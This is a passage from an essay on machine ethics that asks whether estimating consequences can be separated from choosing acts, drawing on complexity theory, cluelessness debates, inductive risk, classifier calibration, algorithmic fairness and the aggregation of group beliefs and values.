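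The work grows much faster when the machine can combine acts. Stenseke explains this with a salad bar. Sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each taste delicious but taste terrible together, so scoring the ingredients one by one will not find the best salad. Two drugs that each help a patient may be fatal together. If the value of a combination can differ from the sum of its parts, the machine has to assess all 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of n acts. If the order of the acts also matters, it has to assess every sequence. Stenseke gives the figures for four acts, and the other rows below follow from the same formulas.

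| Acts available | Choose one act | Choose any combination | Choose any combination, in any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The third column grows exponentially, roughly doubling with each extra act. The last column grows like a factorial, so going from 19 acts to 20 multiplies it by about 20. At a billion questions a second, answering the number of questions in its bottom entry would take about 210 years. If the machine may perform at most two of 20 acts, there are only 210 combinations, or 400 if order matters.

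This growth is in the number of estimates, since each answer from the oracle is an estimate. Stenseke treats it as a difficulty of choosing because the oracle handles prediction, but someone who already had all 1,048,575 answers could find the best plan by reading the list once. The growth belongs to the choice task only if the estimator supplies something more compact than a list, such as a causal model, that the chooser must then search. How hard it is to choose "given this information" therefore depends on the form of the information. The Andersons did not face this problem because Jeremy's users entered a few separate acts by hand.

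Sequences of acts raise another problem for informational separability. Suppose a machine can give Ann an injection today that helps her only if a second one follows tomorrow, when Ben may need the same dose. To predict the effects of today's injection, the estimator has to predict whether Ann will get the second one, and that depends on the machine's own choice rule. A machine that always does the most good might give the dose to Ben, while one that finishes what it has started would give it to Ann. The estimator can avoid predicting the later choice by evaluating only complete plans, such as "inject Ann today and again tomorrow", but then the number of plans grows as in the table. Planning programs often reduce the computation by assuming that the machine will choose the best act at every later step, which builds the rule into the estimates. Over long sequences, it is therefore hard to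 keep the rule out of the estimates without a large amount of computation.

### When the predictor is not perfect

A real machine has to calculate its predictions. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a machine can check a proposed solution that quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield fast methods for every problem in NP. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, though nobody has proved it.

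Prediction with a Bayesian network is NP-hard in general. Stenseke reports a 1990 proof for exact probabilities and a 1993 proof for approximate ones. The difficulty can be shown using a problem in NP, that of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to the letters of a logical formula makes the formula true. One can turn any such formula into a network in which the letters are coin tosses and a final variable is true exactly when the formula is. The final variable has a chance above zero of being true only if some assignment works. A machine that could always calculate this probability quickly could therefore solve the logical problem quickly.

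These are worst-case results. They show that no method handles every network quickly (assuming P ≠ NP, as is widely believed), but the networks a particular machine has to handle may be much easier. If the variables form a chain, with each influencing only the next, the machine can calculate the probabilities in about nv² steps, where n is the number of variables and v is the number of values each can take. Small networks are easy whatever their shape, and people have long used Bayesian networks for medical diagnosis and weather forecasting. Polynomial time doesn't guarantee speed either, since a method that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps would be useless. Stenseke makes several of these qualifications himself, but still concludes firmly that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is correct if "perfect" means guaranteed to find the best act in every possible problem within a reasonable time, but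 it is weak evidence against a machine that only needs to choose well in a hospital ward.

The easy cases can also be misleading. One fast approximation method works only if the network contains no probabilities close to zero, so it can't handle very unlikely disasters, which are among the effects that matter most. Other methods need a network with few connections. A designer can always get one by deleting arrows, but as Stenseke notes, a model simple enough to run quickly may not describe the world correctly. The hardness results also assume that the machine already has the right network. Finding out which arrows belong in it is a separate problem, which scientists spend most of their time on, and a faster computer helps only a little.

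Prediction is harder than choice when the options are a short list of separate acts, because choosing takes one pass through the list while prediction may be intractable. This supports the Andersons' decision to treat information as the bottleneck. Once acts can be combined, both tasks are hard in the worst case. But running time measures only how hard it is to apply a rule. Stenseke observes that picking the act with the highest expected value takes about as long as picking the act with the best worst outcome, though the two rules can recommend different acts. When the Andersons called ethical decision making a considerable challenge, they meant the difficulty of knowing which rule to adopt, which complexity theory does not measure. *On the computational complexity of action evaluations*, an earlier analysis, places consequentialist and duty-based evaluation in equivalent complexity classes,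 so a designer should not assume that moving to duties would make the calculations easy.

### Spending a limited budget

A machine that cannot calculate everything has to decide what to leave out. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal and colleagues turn their trade between breadth and depth into a formula. They represent a moral situation as a network whose points are beings and whose links are the ways they affect one another. Breadth, b, is the number of points plus the number of links that the machine represents. Depth, H, is the number of steps into the future for which it works out the effects. The cost of the calculation is

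αb + βbH^p,

where α and β are positive constants and p is at least 1. The first term is the cost of representing the situation, and the second is the cost of following it forward.

If α, β and p are all 1 and the budget is 120, a machine that represents a total of 10 points and links can look 11 steps ahead. With 20 it can look 5 steps ahead, and with 40 only 2. Adding a being can use more of the budget than adding a single point, because each new being can bring several links. Five people who all affect one another have 10 links between them, for a breadth of 15, while ten people have 45 links, for a breadth of 55.

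Kanwal and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with an invented content moderation case. An online community contains two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links the two sides. The moderator can sanction only the extremists, or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation at first but cause resentment that fades slowly. The table shows how the total value of each policy varies with how far ahead the machine looks. Less negative values are better.

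| Steps ahead | Sanction extremists only | Sanction extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | **−0.088** |
| 10 | **−0.581** | −0.715 |
| No limit | **−0.634** | −0.955 |

A machine that looks two steps ahead chooses the harsher policy, because the backlash comes after that. Its regret, meaning how much worse its choice turns out than the best available act, is about 0.32.

Too little breadth can do the same damage. If the machine saves computation by treating the extremists and the connector as one unit, it has to sanction all three or none of them. The best policy is then not among its options, however far ahead it looks. Simplifying the estimator in this way therefore changes what the chooser can choose, although an engineer might think it only removes some detail.

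The numbers come from a model that Kanwal and colleagues built to illustrate the point, so they do not measure how often real moderators face such reversals. The framework also assumes that the machine has an accurate model of how people affect one another and what is good for them, and that it finds the best plan within whatever it represents. In practice, errors in any of these could easily matter more than the split between breadth and depth. I still expect the basic trade-off to hold for almost any machine that predicts by simulating, because each further step takes more work when the machine follows more beings.

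The model also discounts future outcomes, so everything beyond a certain point adds up to very little, and the machine can stop looking ahead there with little risk. Someone who thinks that suffering in 300 years matters as much as suffering now cannot use discounting to justify stopping.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

Lenman (2000) argued in *Consequentialism and cluelessness* that the consequences we cannot foresee far outweigh those we can. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* set out the steps of the argument. Acts that affect who will exist usually have vast effects that we cannot trace, since each new person will do things that nobody else would have done and may have descendants. Many of the most important acts affect who will exist, and a great many apparently trivial acts help to bring such acts about. So if rightness depends on all the consequences, we have almost no idea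 which acts are right. Lenman concluded that consequentialism cannot give us the guidance that a moral theory should.

In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves (2016) examines two attempts to show that the foreseeable effects still settle which act is actually better. The first, which Moore suggested and the philosopher J. J. C. Smart adopted, is that effects die away like ripples on a pond. Greaves replies with the example of helping an old lady across a road. This slightly delays other people on their way home, and a delay of a few seconds can change which child a couple conceives. The differences between what the two possible children would do are likely to matter far more than the help did, and they multiply with each generation.

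The second attempt is to say that the unforeseeable effects, good and bad, will cancel out. Greaves answers with the theory of random walks. If each of n independent effects is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of n. With 10,000 effects, that size averages about 80 units. If the foreseeable benefit is a single unit, the act with that benefit has only about a 50.4% chance of being better.

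Greaves accepts this result about which act is *actually* better but denies that it matters for decisions, because decisions can use expected value. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator, but not helping her might do so just as plausibly. If we should give the two possibilities equal probability, they don't affect the difference in expected value. The 10,000 random effects make the outcome very uncertain, but on average they add zero, so the expected advantage is still one unit.

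This reply relies on a principle of indifference, under which we give equal probability to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman rejects the principle, and applying it without restriction does produce contradictions. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, you might give "red" a probability of ½, because the cover is either red or not, or 1/n, because red is one of n colours. Greaves thinks this shows only that the principle needs restricting. We rely on some version of it whenever we bet on an unknown coin or interpret a medical trial, and the two stories about the dictator match so exactly that it is hard to see any reason to believe one over the other.

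Greaves calls these cases *simple cluelessness* and thinks they are harmless. In *complex cluelessness*, we have some reasons to expect the unforeseeable effects of one act to be substantially better, other reasons to expect them to be substantially worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. The main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Evaluators can estimate how many young children's deaths the nets prevent. But preventing those deaths also changes the size of the future population, through the children's descendants and changes in how many children families have. The effects of that change may be larger than the direct benefit, and there are serious arguments both that they are good and that they are bad. These arguments are not symmetric, so the principle of indifference does not justify giving them equal weight.

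One response is to settle on a probability anyway and maximise expected value as usual. Greaves allows that this may be correct, but she also explores representing the agent's state of mind by a set of probability functions. Suppose that donating has a direct benefit of 10 and knock-on effects worth either +40 or −40. One reasonable probability function gives the good effects a 60% chance, so the expected value of donating is 10 + 8 = 18. Another gives them a 30% chance, so it is 10 − 16 = −6. Not donating has a value of 0, so the two functions disagree about which option has the higher expected value. A liberal rule permits an act unless some other act does better on every function, so it permits both options. A restrictive rule permits an act only if no other act does better on any function, so it permits neither option.

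*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases of cluelessness fails, and that the problem is worse than she believes. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, agrees that orthodox decision theory cannot handle the problem, but describes it without sets of probabilities.

In simple cases, a program can ignore effects such as those of delaying strangers by three seconds, because including them properly would change nothing. But any program that stops looking ahead at some point treats all later effects as though they balanced out, and its designers may never have asked whether that is reasonable. In the moderation example, stopping after two steps gave the wrong answer because the later backlash was worse under one policy than the other. Complex cluelessness also affects the choice task, because if the estimator reports several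 probability functions to reflect the uncertainty, somebody has to extend the choice rule to deal with them. The rule works unchanged with a single function, but choosing that function settles a controversial question during estimation.

### A standard of rightness or a method of deciding

Many utilitarians think Lenman's objection is misdirected. They distinguish a *standard of rightness* (what makes an act right) from a *decision method* (how an agent should choose). An act can be right because it has the best consequences even if nobody could have known this beforehand, just as a chess move can be the winning one although neither player sees why. The usual references for this distinction are R. Eugene Bales (1971) and Peter Railton (1984). Stenseke, who cites Bales, notes that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick also offered their principle as a standard. This fits Bentham's remark that nobody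 needs to run through the whole procedure before every judgement.

Several replies to Lenman argue this way. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as his article, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that we have to ask what matters before asking whether we can track it, and that invisible consequences plainly still matter. Dorsey (2012) argues in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* that our ignorance should trouble consequentialists no more than general scepticism troubles people who believe in an external world. Williamson (2022), in *On Cluelessness*, doubts more generally that failing to guide action counts against a theory. Others find it hard to accept a standard so far beyond our reach. Mason, for example, thinks it very odd to define rightness by effects centuries away, even though our acts cause them.

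However well this defence works for the theory, a machine needs a decision method as well as a standard. The obvious method is to maximise expected value, but Feldman (2006) argues in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* that this makes matters worse. Feldman uses an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which Dr. Jill's patient has a nasty disease. Drug B would certainly cure him with some side effects, an outcome worth +75. One of drugs A and C would cure him completely (+100) and the other would kill him (−100), but she does not know which. Giving no treatment is worth −50. If A and C are equally likely to be the fatal drug, each has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, so she should prescribe B. This seems sensible, even though B is certainly not the treatment with the best actual outcome.

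Feldman objects that the case works only because the philosopher has already supplied the list of acts, outcomes, values and probabilities. A real doctor would have to list every alternative and every possible outcome of each, then assign each outcome a value and a probability on her evidence, before multiplying and adding. Feldman found at least 24,000 prescription drugs available in the United States. A doctor can also vary the dose or combine drugs, and there are about 288 million possible pairs. Each outcome is a complete way the world might go, including what the patient's grandchildren do. Finding the act with the best actual consequences was already daunting, and Feldman calls the doctor's task "double-daunting".

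Greaves replies that Feldman asks for too much, because comparing two acts requires only the *difference* between their expected values. Anything equally probable under both cancels out and need not be listed. Dr. Jill needs to know only what would probably change if she prescribed B instead of A, not the value of the whole future. This seems right, and it is how people compare options. It also helps in designing a machine, since a program that estimates differences can leave out most of the world. But estimating the difference does not produce the list of acts to compare, and it does not help when the difference itself is complex and disputed, as it is with the bednets.

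A machine can also do some of Feldman's steps better than Dr. Jill can. It can quickly list 24,000 drugs, and even 288 million pairs of them. It has much less of an advantage in estimating the probability of what each pair would do to this patient, because nobody has data on most pairs. To keep the task manageable, somebody will restrict the machine to the "salient" options and outcomes, but Feldman asks how one would know which these are. An outcome is salient partly because it is likely and partly because it would matter, and judging whether it would matter requires some knowledge of the choice rule.

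Alternatively, a machine can use a method that does not calculate expected value every time. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* proposes an imaginary medical agent, HedonMed, which has a utilitarian standard but accepts any act that is good enough, not only the best. HedonMed calculates when it has the information and the time. When it predicts that it will not finish, it follows rules of thumb like those the philosopher R. M. Hare recommended for everyday life, such as taking the medicine the doctor prescribes. It keeps calculating in the meantime and replaces the rule's answer if it finds a better one. Nobody has built HedonMed, and according to the paper, the necessary technology does not yet exist.

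When HedonMed follows a rule of thumb, it does not pass an estimate of consequences to a separate chooser. The estimating mostly happened earlier, when somebody judged that acting on the rule tends to turn out well. Designers who use the standard to pick a method must also estimate how the machine's choices would turn out under each method. They can measure this over months or years, perhaps in trials, but they cannot follow the effects through the next few centuries any better than Dr. Jill can.

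## What the estimate must contain for the choice to be right

Suppose that an act has a 90% chance of doing a little good, worth +1, and a 10% chance of doing serious harm, worth −20. A machine that receives only the most likely outcome will act, because +1 is better than the 0 from doing nothing. But the act's expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1, so acting is the wrong choice every time, even though the prediction of +1 is correct nine times out of ten.

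The Andersons' formula avoids this mistake because it multiplies each effect by its probability. But its result, −1.1, is also a single number, and it is enough only for a machine that maximises expected value. A machine that picks the act with the best worst outcome needs the value of that outcome, −20, but not its 10% probability. A machine that accepts a risk of serious harm only when the probability is below some limit needs both figures.

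Even complete probabilities for each person can leave out information that a rule requires. Suppose that act C gives Ann and Ben +10 each if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, while act D gives +10 to Ann on heads and to Ben on tails. Each of them has a 50% chance of +10 under either act, so the Andersons' table is identical for both acts, with a total of 10. This does not matter to an act utilitarian, because a sum of expected values does not depend on whether people's outcomes are correlated. But someone who wanted to be sure that at least one of them benefited would choose D, and someone who minded one doing better than the other would choose C. To let these people choose, the estimator must give the probability of each combination of outcomes for Ann and Ben.

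### When a single number is enough

A point estimate is a single number given for an uncertain quantity, in place of the full range of possibilities and their probabilities. Sometimes it is all the chooser needs. Suppose that a charity kitchen must decide how many meals to cook before it knows how many people will come, and that the loss from cooking a meals when X people come is the square of the error, (a − X)². If X has mean μ and variance σ², the expected loss is

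(a − μ)² + σ².

The kitchen cannot change σ², so it should cook μ meals. Two forecasts with the same mean would lead it to the same decision, however much they differed otherwise. Economists call this *certainty equivalence*, because the kitchen acts as if it were certain that μ people were coming. Herbert Simon (1956) and Henri Theil (1957) proved similar results for plans with many steps, in which the best first step is the one a planner would take if every uncertain quantity were sure to equal its mean. The results require a quadratic loss, effects that depend linearly on the planner's acts, and uncertainty that those acts do not change.

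A quadratic loss is convenient, but it implies that one meal too few is exactly as bad as one too many. If the kitchen thinks that turning away a hungry person is nine times as bad as wasting a meal, the mean is the wrong number. Cooking one more meal saves 9 units of loss if somebody turns up to eat it and wastes 1 unit if nobody does. The kitchen should therefore keep adding meals until

9 × P(X > a) = 1 × P(X ≤ a),

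which happens where P(X ≤ a) = 0.9, at the 90th percentile of demand.

If demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the mean is 50 and the 90th percentile is 90. Cooking 50 meals gives an expected loss of 125, and cooking 90 gives 45. If demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40 and 60, the mean is still 50 but the best number to cook is 58, so the mean alone is not enough to determine how many meals to cook.

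The kitchen could explain its priorities to the forecaster and ask for the 90th percentile directly. That number would be exactly right for the kitchen's purpose, but it would depend on how the kitchen weighs hunger against waste. A second kitchen that considered waste just as bad as hunger would need the median instead. A forecast of the whole distribution works for both, and the forecaster can make it without knowing either kitchen's priorities. This is the best case for informational separability, but the estimator has to do more work. Rare outcomes are the hardest to estimate because few records contain them, and the extra work is wasted on a quadratic problem, which needs only the mean.

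### Accepting a hypothesis or reporting a probability

Philosophers of science have argued about the same choice since the 1950s. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientific method itself requires value judgments, because it involves accepting and rejecting hypotheses, as nearly everyone agreed. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked themselves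 the question in those terms.

If this is right, nobody can do the estimation task without doing some of the choice task, because deciding what to count as a fact requires some of the moral judgement.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted most of this argument but drew the opposite conclusion. Suppose scientists test a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and find no active virus, which makes it highly probable that the whole batch is safe. Whether that probability is high enough depends on what the vaccine is for, such as inoculating children or pet monkeys, and the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't specify its use.

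Suppose a safe injection is worth +1 to whoever gets it, and a contaminated one is worth −1,000 for a child and −50 for a monkey. Injecting is the better choice when the probability that the batch is safe exceeds 1,000/1,001 (about 0.999) for the child and 50/51 (about 0.980) for the monkey. If the probability is 0.995, the vet should use the batch and the doctor should not. A scientist who announces that the batch is safe therefore misleads the doctor, and one who announces that it is unsafe misleads the vet. Always applying the strictest standard does not solve the problem, because it can give the wrong answer to people with less at stake.

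Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let each user combine those probabilities with the values at stake. The Andersons proposed the same division of labour for machines half a century later. Jeffrey also allowed that a scientist might make a separate decision for each user, but the scientist would then be openly taking on the choice task.

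Rudner had already answered a proposal of this kind in 1953. He argued that anyone who determines that a hypothesis has probability p accepts another hypothesis, that its probability is p. That acceptance can also be mistaken, and if accepting hypotheses requires value judgements, so does this. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. He counted Rudner's objection among the weightiest against his view, along with the lack of a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. He also admitted that physics books list Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving their probability. He wrote that these difficulties "may be fatal", but that they could not rescue the view that scientists accept hypotheses.

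As a point of logic, Jeffrey's reply answers the rejoinder. People can be 80% confident of rain without having a belief about their own confidence, and a program can calculate 0.995 without accepting anything. But somebody still has to decide that the figure is good enough to send to the doctor. That person has chosen which tests to include, which statistical model to use and when to stop checking, and could reasonably have checked longer because children were involved. Even the number of decimal places can matter. If the report gives whole percentages, probabilities of 0.9985 and 0.9995 both appear as 100%, although the doctor should refuse the batch in the first case and use it in the second. It is easy to report more digits, but further tests may be expensive.

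Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics were right to fault Rudner's original argument, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Part of the argument concerns how advisers have to report their results. For example, an adviser who must describe a risk as "low", "medium" or "high" has to decide which label to give a borderline risk, and a minister will probably respond differently depending on the label.

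Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to what scientists do before they report anything. *Inductive risk*, a term from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas argued that scientists take similar risks when they choose a method, classify data and interpret results. The main examples come from studies of whether dioxins, a group of pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals.

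Such a study compares animals that received the chemical with others that did not. Some animals in both groups will develop cancer, so the researchers need a standard for how large the difference in cancer rates must be before they attribute it to the dose. A strict standard produces fewer false positives, in which a harmless dose appears to cause cancer, but more false negatives, in which a harmful one appears harmless. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both at once.

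Suppose the dose raises the cancer rate by twice the standard error, which measures how much the difference between groups varies by chance. A one-sided test at the 5% level will miss the effect about 36% of the time, and one at the 1% level will miss it about 63% of the time. If the chemical is as likely to be harmful as not, the stricter level is better only when a false positive is more than about 6.7 times as bad as a false negative. A regulator, a chemical company and someone living beside an incinerator may disagree about whether it is that much worse. Douglas notes that researchers usually choose the level by following the custom of their field or the settings of their software.

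Jeffrey could say that the researchers should publish the full data and let readers apply their own standards. This is a good answer for the significance level, but it works less well for earlier decisions, such as whether an ambiguous tissue sample shows a tumour. Once a pathologist has recorded "tumour", readers may never learn that the case was doubtful, so they cannot adjust for it. Douglas makes this point against Jeffrey and the philosopher Ernan McMullin, who also wanted to leave the consequences of error to those who apply the science. The pathologist could, and perhaps should, record a probability for every sample, but no study can avoid settling some doubts along the way.

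Douglas's argument counts against the idea that people with limited time can produce estimates while knowing nothing about what depends on them. It does not challenge conceptual separability, because Douglas does not claim that values can turn weak evidence into strong evidence. As Hempel held, value judgements have no bearing on whether a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis, given the background assumptions.

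### Labels and scores

Many machine-learning programs are classifiers, which sort cases into categories. Some output only a label, such as "will repay" or "will default", which resembles Rudner's accepted hypothesis. Others output a score, which can serve as Jeffrey's reported probability.

Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, explain the difference with a bank loan. Let p be the probability that the applicant repays, α the bank's profit if so, β its loss if the applicant defaults, and γ what the bank could earn by putting the money elsewhere. Lending has an expected value of pα − (1 − p)β, so the bank should lend when

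p > (β + γ) / (α + β).

With invented values of α = 10, β = 90 and γ = 2, the threshold is 0.92. A classifier trained to give the correct label as often as possible will normally output "will repay" whenever p is above 0.5. For an applicant with p = 0.8, that label is probably correct, but lending to her has an expected value of 8 − 18 = −10, while the alternative investment earns 2. If the profit from a repaid loan rises to 20, the threshold drops to about 0.84, even if the applicant's probability of repaying stays the same. A modeller who doesn't know α, β and γ therefore cannot supply a useful label, however good the data are.

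The modeller can supply a probability without knowing them, but many programs output scores that only rank people. A score of 0.8 is *calibrated* if about 80% of the people who receive it repay. The bank can't compare an uncalibrated score with 0.92, so Scantamburlo and colleagues require the modeller to deliver either a calibrated model or a function that converts its scores into probabilities. If 85% of all applicants repay, a program that gives everyone 0.85 is perfectly calibrated, but the bank can't use it to choose between applicants. This is one reason the bank also needs to know how well the model performs.

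If the threshold will always be 0.92, the modeller can be careless about applicants far from it, because confusing 0.3 with 0.5 never changes a decision. Scantamburlo and colleagues point out that this saving disappears when the threshold may move or the modeller does not know it, since the model must then be accurate over the whole range. (A later section discusses training predictors directly on the quality of decisions.)

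The bank example also makes the two tasks look more separable than they usually are. A higher interest rate raises α, but it may make repayment harder and so lower p. The modeller then has to predict repayment under each set of terms the bank might offer. This still requires knowing only the bank's options, not its values, but past records may contain very few loans on the new terms. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) raise the general problem in their critique of systems that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour. They argue that good predictions may not lead to good decisions, because predicting an outcome differs from knowing how an intervention would change it. They add that the cases a system is used on rarely match those in its training data.

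### Fair predictions and fair decisions

Research on algorithmic fairness, which examines whether such systems treat groups of people justly, has produced its own version of the Andersons' claim. Scantamburlo and colleagues object to describing predictions themselves as fair or unfair, as much of the field does. They argue that a prediction affects nobody until someone acts on it, so only the whole system can be fair or unfair. They separate a *prediction-modeller*, who should provide accurate probabilities, from a *decision-maker*, who chooses the goal and the fairness standard. In practice these are often different people, departments or companies.

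Their separation is not a clean one, because each party needs things from the other. The table gives the minimum.

| The decision-maker wants | Decision-maker tells the modeller | Modeller gives the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| The most utility | What to predict | The model, its performance, and a way to turn scores into probabilities |
| The most utility within a limit set by group fairness | What to predict, and which groups to protect | The model, its performance, a separate conversion for each group, and how probabilities are spread within each group |

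The estimate must include the last item because many fairness standards require a different threshold for each group. To accept the same share of both groups, the bank must know how many people in each group lie above any given probability. So changing the choice rule changes what the estimate must contain, although the modeller needs to know only which groups matter, not why. Some methods instead build fairness into the model during training. With these, the decision-maker may have to fix the choice rule in advance and lose the freedom to change it later.

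In *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, Beigang (2022) also divides the system into a predictive model and a decision function, but holds that each can be unfair in its own way. The model turns facts about a person into a probability, and the decision function turns that probability, sometimes along with the original facts, into a decision. In Beigang's example, the model gives Alice, who earns $35,000 a year and has never paid late, a 14.8% probability of default. The bank lends to anyone below 30%, so she gets the loan. *Predictive fairness* requires that the model's errors not be biased against a group. *Allocative fairness* requires that the decisions would distribute the good in question justly if the predictions were perfect.

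Two invented cases show why repairs depend on whether the fault is in the predictive model or the decision function. In the first, a program predicts a person's risk of offending from their neighbourhood alone and recommends extra monitoring for anyone whose predicted risk is above 0.7. Two of four white people and two of four non-white people go on to offend. Among those who do not, the average prediction is 0.2 for the white people and 0.5 for the non-white people. Assuming that only offenders deserve monitoring, the model needs fixing and the decision function does not, because perfect predictions would lead the function to recommend monitoring for exactly the right people.

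In the second case, a university admits applicants whose predicted chance of success is above 0.7. The predictions are equally good for applicants with and without dyslexia, but the university admits one of the four with dyslexia and two of the four without. If dyslexia should not affect anyone's chance of admission, better predictions will not help, and Beigang suggests a lower cut-off for dyslexic applicants.

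The model in this example outputs only two values, 0.8 for high-school grades of A or B and 0.4 for anything lower. The three rejected applicants with dyslexia have grades of C, D and E, so they all score 0.4. A lower cut-off would therefore admit all three or none, but equal admission rates require admitting exactly one. Beigang's decision function has access to the original grades, so it could admit the applicant with the C. A chooser who received only the scores could not tell the three apart, so the new rule needs a more detailed prediction than the old one did.

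Beigang considers the objection that predicting and deciding cannot be told apart. Some philosophers use decision theory to evaluate beliefs, as though believing were a way of pursuing accuracy, and others treat some collective decisions as correct or incorrect, as though deciding were a way of finding something out. Beigang answers that people do not choose beliefs the way they choose acts, and that in any case it is clear whether a particular program is predicting an event or granting a loan. That seems right, and it is enough to make the two tasks conceptually separable.

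Lazar and Stone (2023) argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that moral norms apply to predictions directly, so a modeller has to consider more than accuracy. On their principle, a model is just only if its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups cannot improve without a disproportionate loss of performance for advantaged ones. Deciding how large a loss is disproportionate takes a value judgement, which the modeller must make or get from someone else before finishing the estimate. A modeller who maximises average accuracy alone will usually favour the larger group, since it contributes most of the cases.

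Lazar and Stone nevertheless want to keep the morality of prediction separate from the morality of decisions. An organisation that cites a prediction to justify its decision argues in a circle if it has already judged the prediction by the decisions it leads to. They therefore recommend testing a model over a range of reasonable thresholds and leaving the choice among them to whoever has the authority to make it. Some circularity remains, because somebody must decide which thresholds are reasonable. But it is much easier to agree that a bank's lending threshold will lie between 0.8 and 0.95 than to agree on 0.92, and if a model performs well throughout that range, the judgement that it is a good model does not depend on which threshold is chosen.

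### Many estimators and many evaluators

The discussion so far has used one set of probabilities and one set of values. A public body, or a machine that acts for one, may have to combine several people's probabilities and values. The obvious plan is for experts to combine their probabilities and citizens, separately, to combine their values. The machine then maximises expected value with the results.

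Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, proved that this plan conflicts with a very modest form of respect for people's preferences. They start from the standard theory for an individual, who forms beliefs and values independently and then maximises expected utility. To extend it to a group, they impose these conditions:

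1. The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values.
2. If all the members have the same beliefs, the group has those beliefs too.
3. The group's choices are Pareto optimal, so it never picks one act when another is better by every member's own lights.

The only procedures that satisfy all of them are dictatorial about beliefs, which means that one member's probabilities always become the group's.

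For example, suppose two farmers, Ann and Ben, are thinking of swapping fields for a year. Ann would get a field that does well in wet years and Ben one that does well in dry years, so rain would make the swap good for her and bad for him. Ann is 90% sure of rain, and Ben is 90% sure of drought.

| | Probability of rain | Value of swap if wet | Value of swap if dry | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
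| Ann | 0.9 | +1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Ben | 0.1 | −1 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Averages | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Both want to swap, and each expects to gain 0.8. But the average probability of rain is 0.5 and the average value is 0 in either kind of year, so a machine that works from the averages calculates no benefit. If the effort of swapping reduces each one's gain by 0.1, they still expect to gain 0.7 each, but the machine calculates a loss of 0.1 and advises against swapping.

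Unequal weights do not solve the problem. If Ann's beliefs get weight λ and her values get weight μ, with the rest going to Ben, the swap's group value before costs is 0.8 × (2λ − 1) × (2μ − 1). This reaches 0.8 only if both weights are 1 or both are 0, which means either Ann or Ben decides everything. With any other weights, some cost below 0.8 will make the machine reject a swap that both farmers still want. The theorem applies to every way of combining beliefs, not only to averaging.

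Several responses weaken the third condition. Ann and Ben both favor the swap only because they disagree about the weather, and if they had the same information, at least one of them would probably lose interest. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence for the swap. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler adapt the Pareto condition so that the group must follow a shared preference only where its members agree about the relevant probabilities. This makes it possible again to average beliefs and values separately, and their condition also implies that the group's beliefs and values are each weighted averages of the members'.

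Another problem with averaging beliefs is that the result can depend on whether the group averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, for an average of 0.7. A report then arrives that is twice as likely if rain is coming as if it is not. Updating first and then averaging gives about 0.81, while updating the average gives about 0.82. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that, given weak further conditions, a group can stay rational through such changes only if it averages values in the ordinary way and combines beliefs geometrically. For two forecasters with equal weight, this means taking the square root of the product of their odds. Their initial odds of 9 and 1 combine to 3, a probability of 0.75, and the report doubles this to 6, or about 0.86. The forecasters get the same result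 if they update before combining their odds.

These results make the separate plan workable for a group willing to overrule some unanimous preferences. An act utilitarian may well accept that, since what matters under the theory is what actually happens to Ann and Ben, not what they expect. Someone who thinks two adults may swap fields if they both want to will not accept it, so for that person a single pooled probability of rain is not enough. The chooser also needs to know how likely Ann and Ben each think rain is, and to match each person's beliefs with that person's values.

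## How the choice determines which facts to gather and how accurately

An agent cannot investigate everything before acting, so it must decide which facts are worth finding out and when an estimate is accurate enough. The sensible basis for deciding is how much a better estimate would improve the choice. Information then has to flow from the choice task back to the estimation task, the opposite of the direction the Andersons described.

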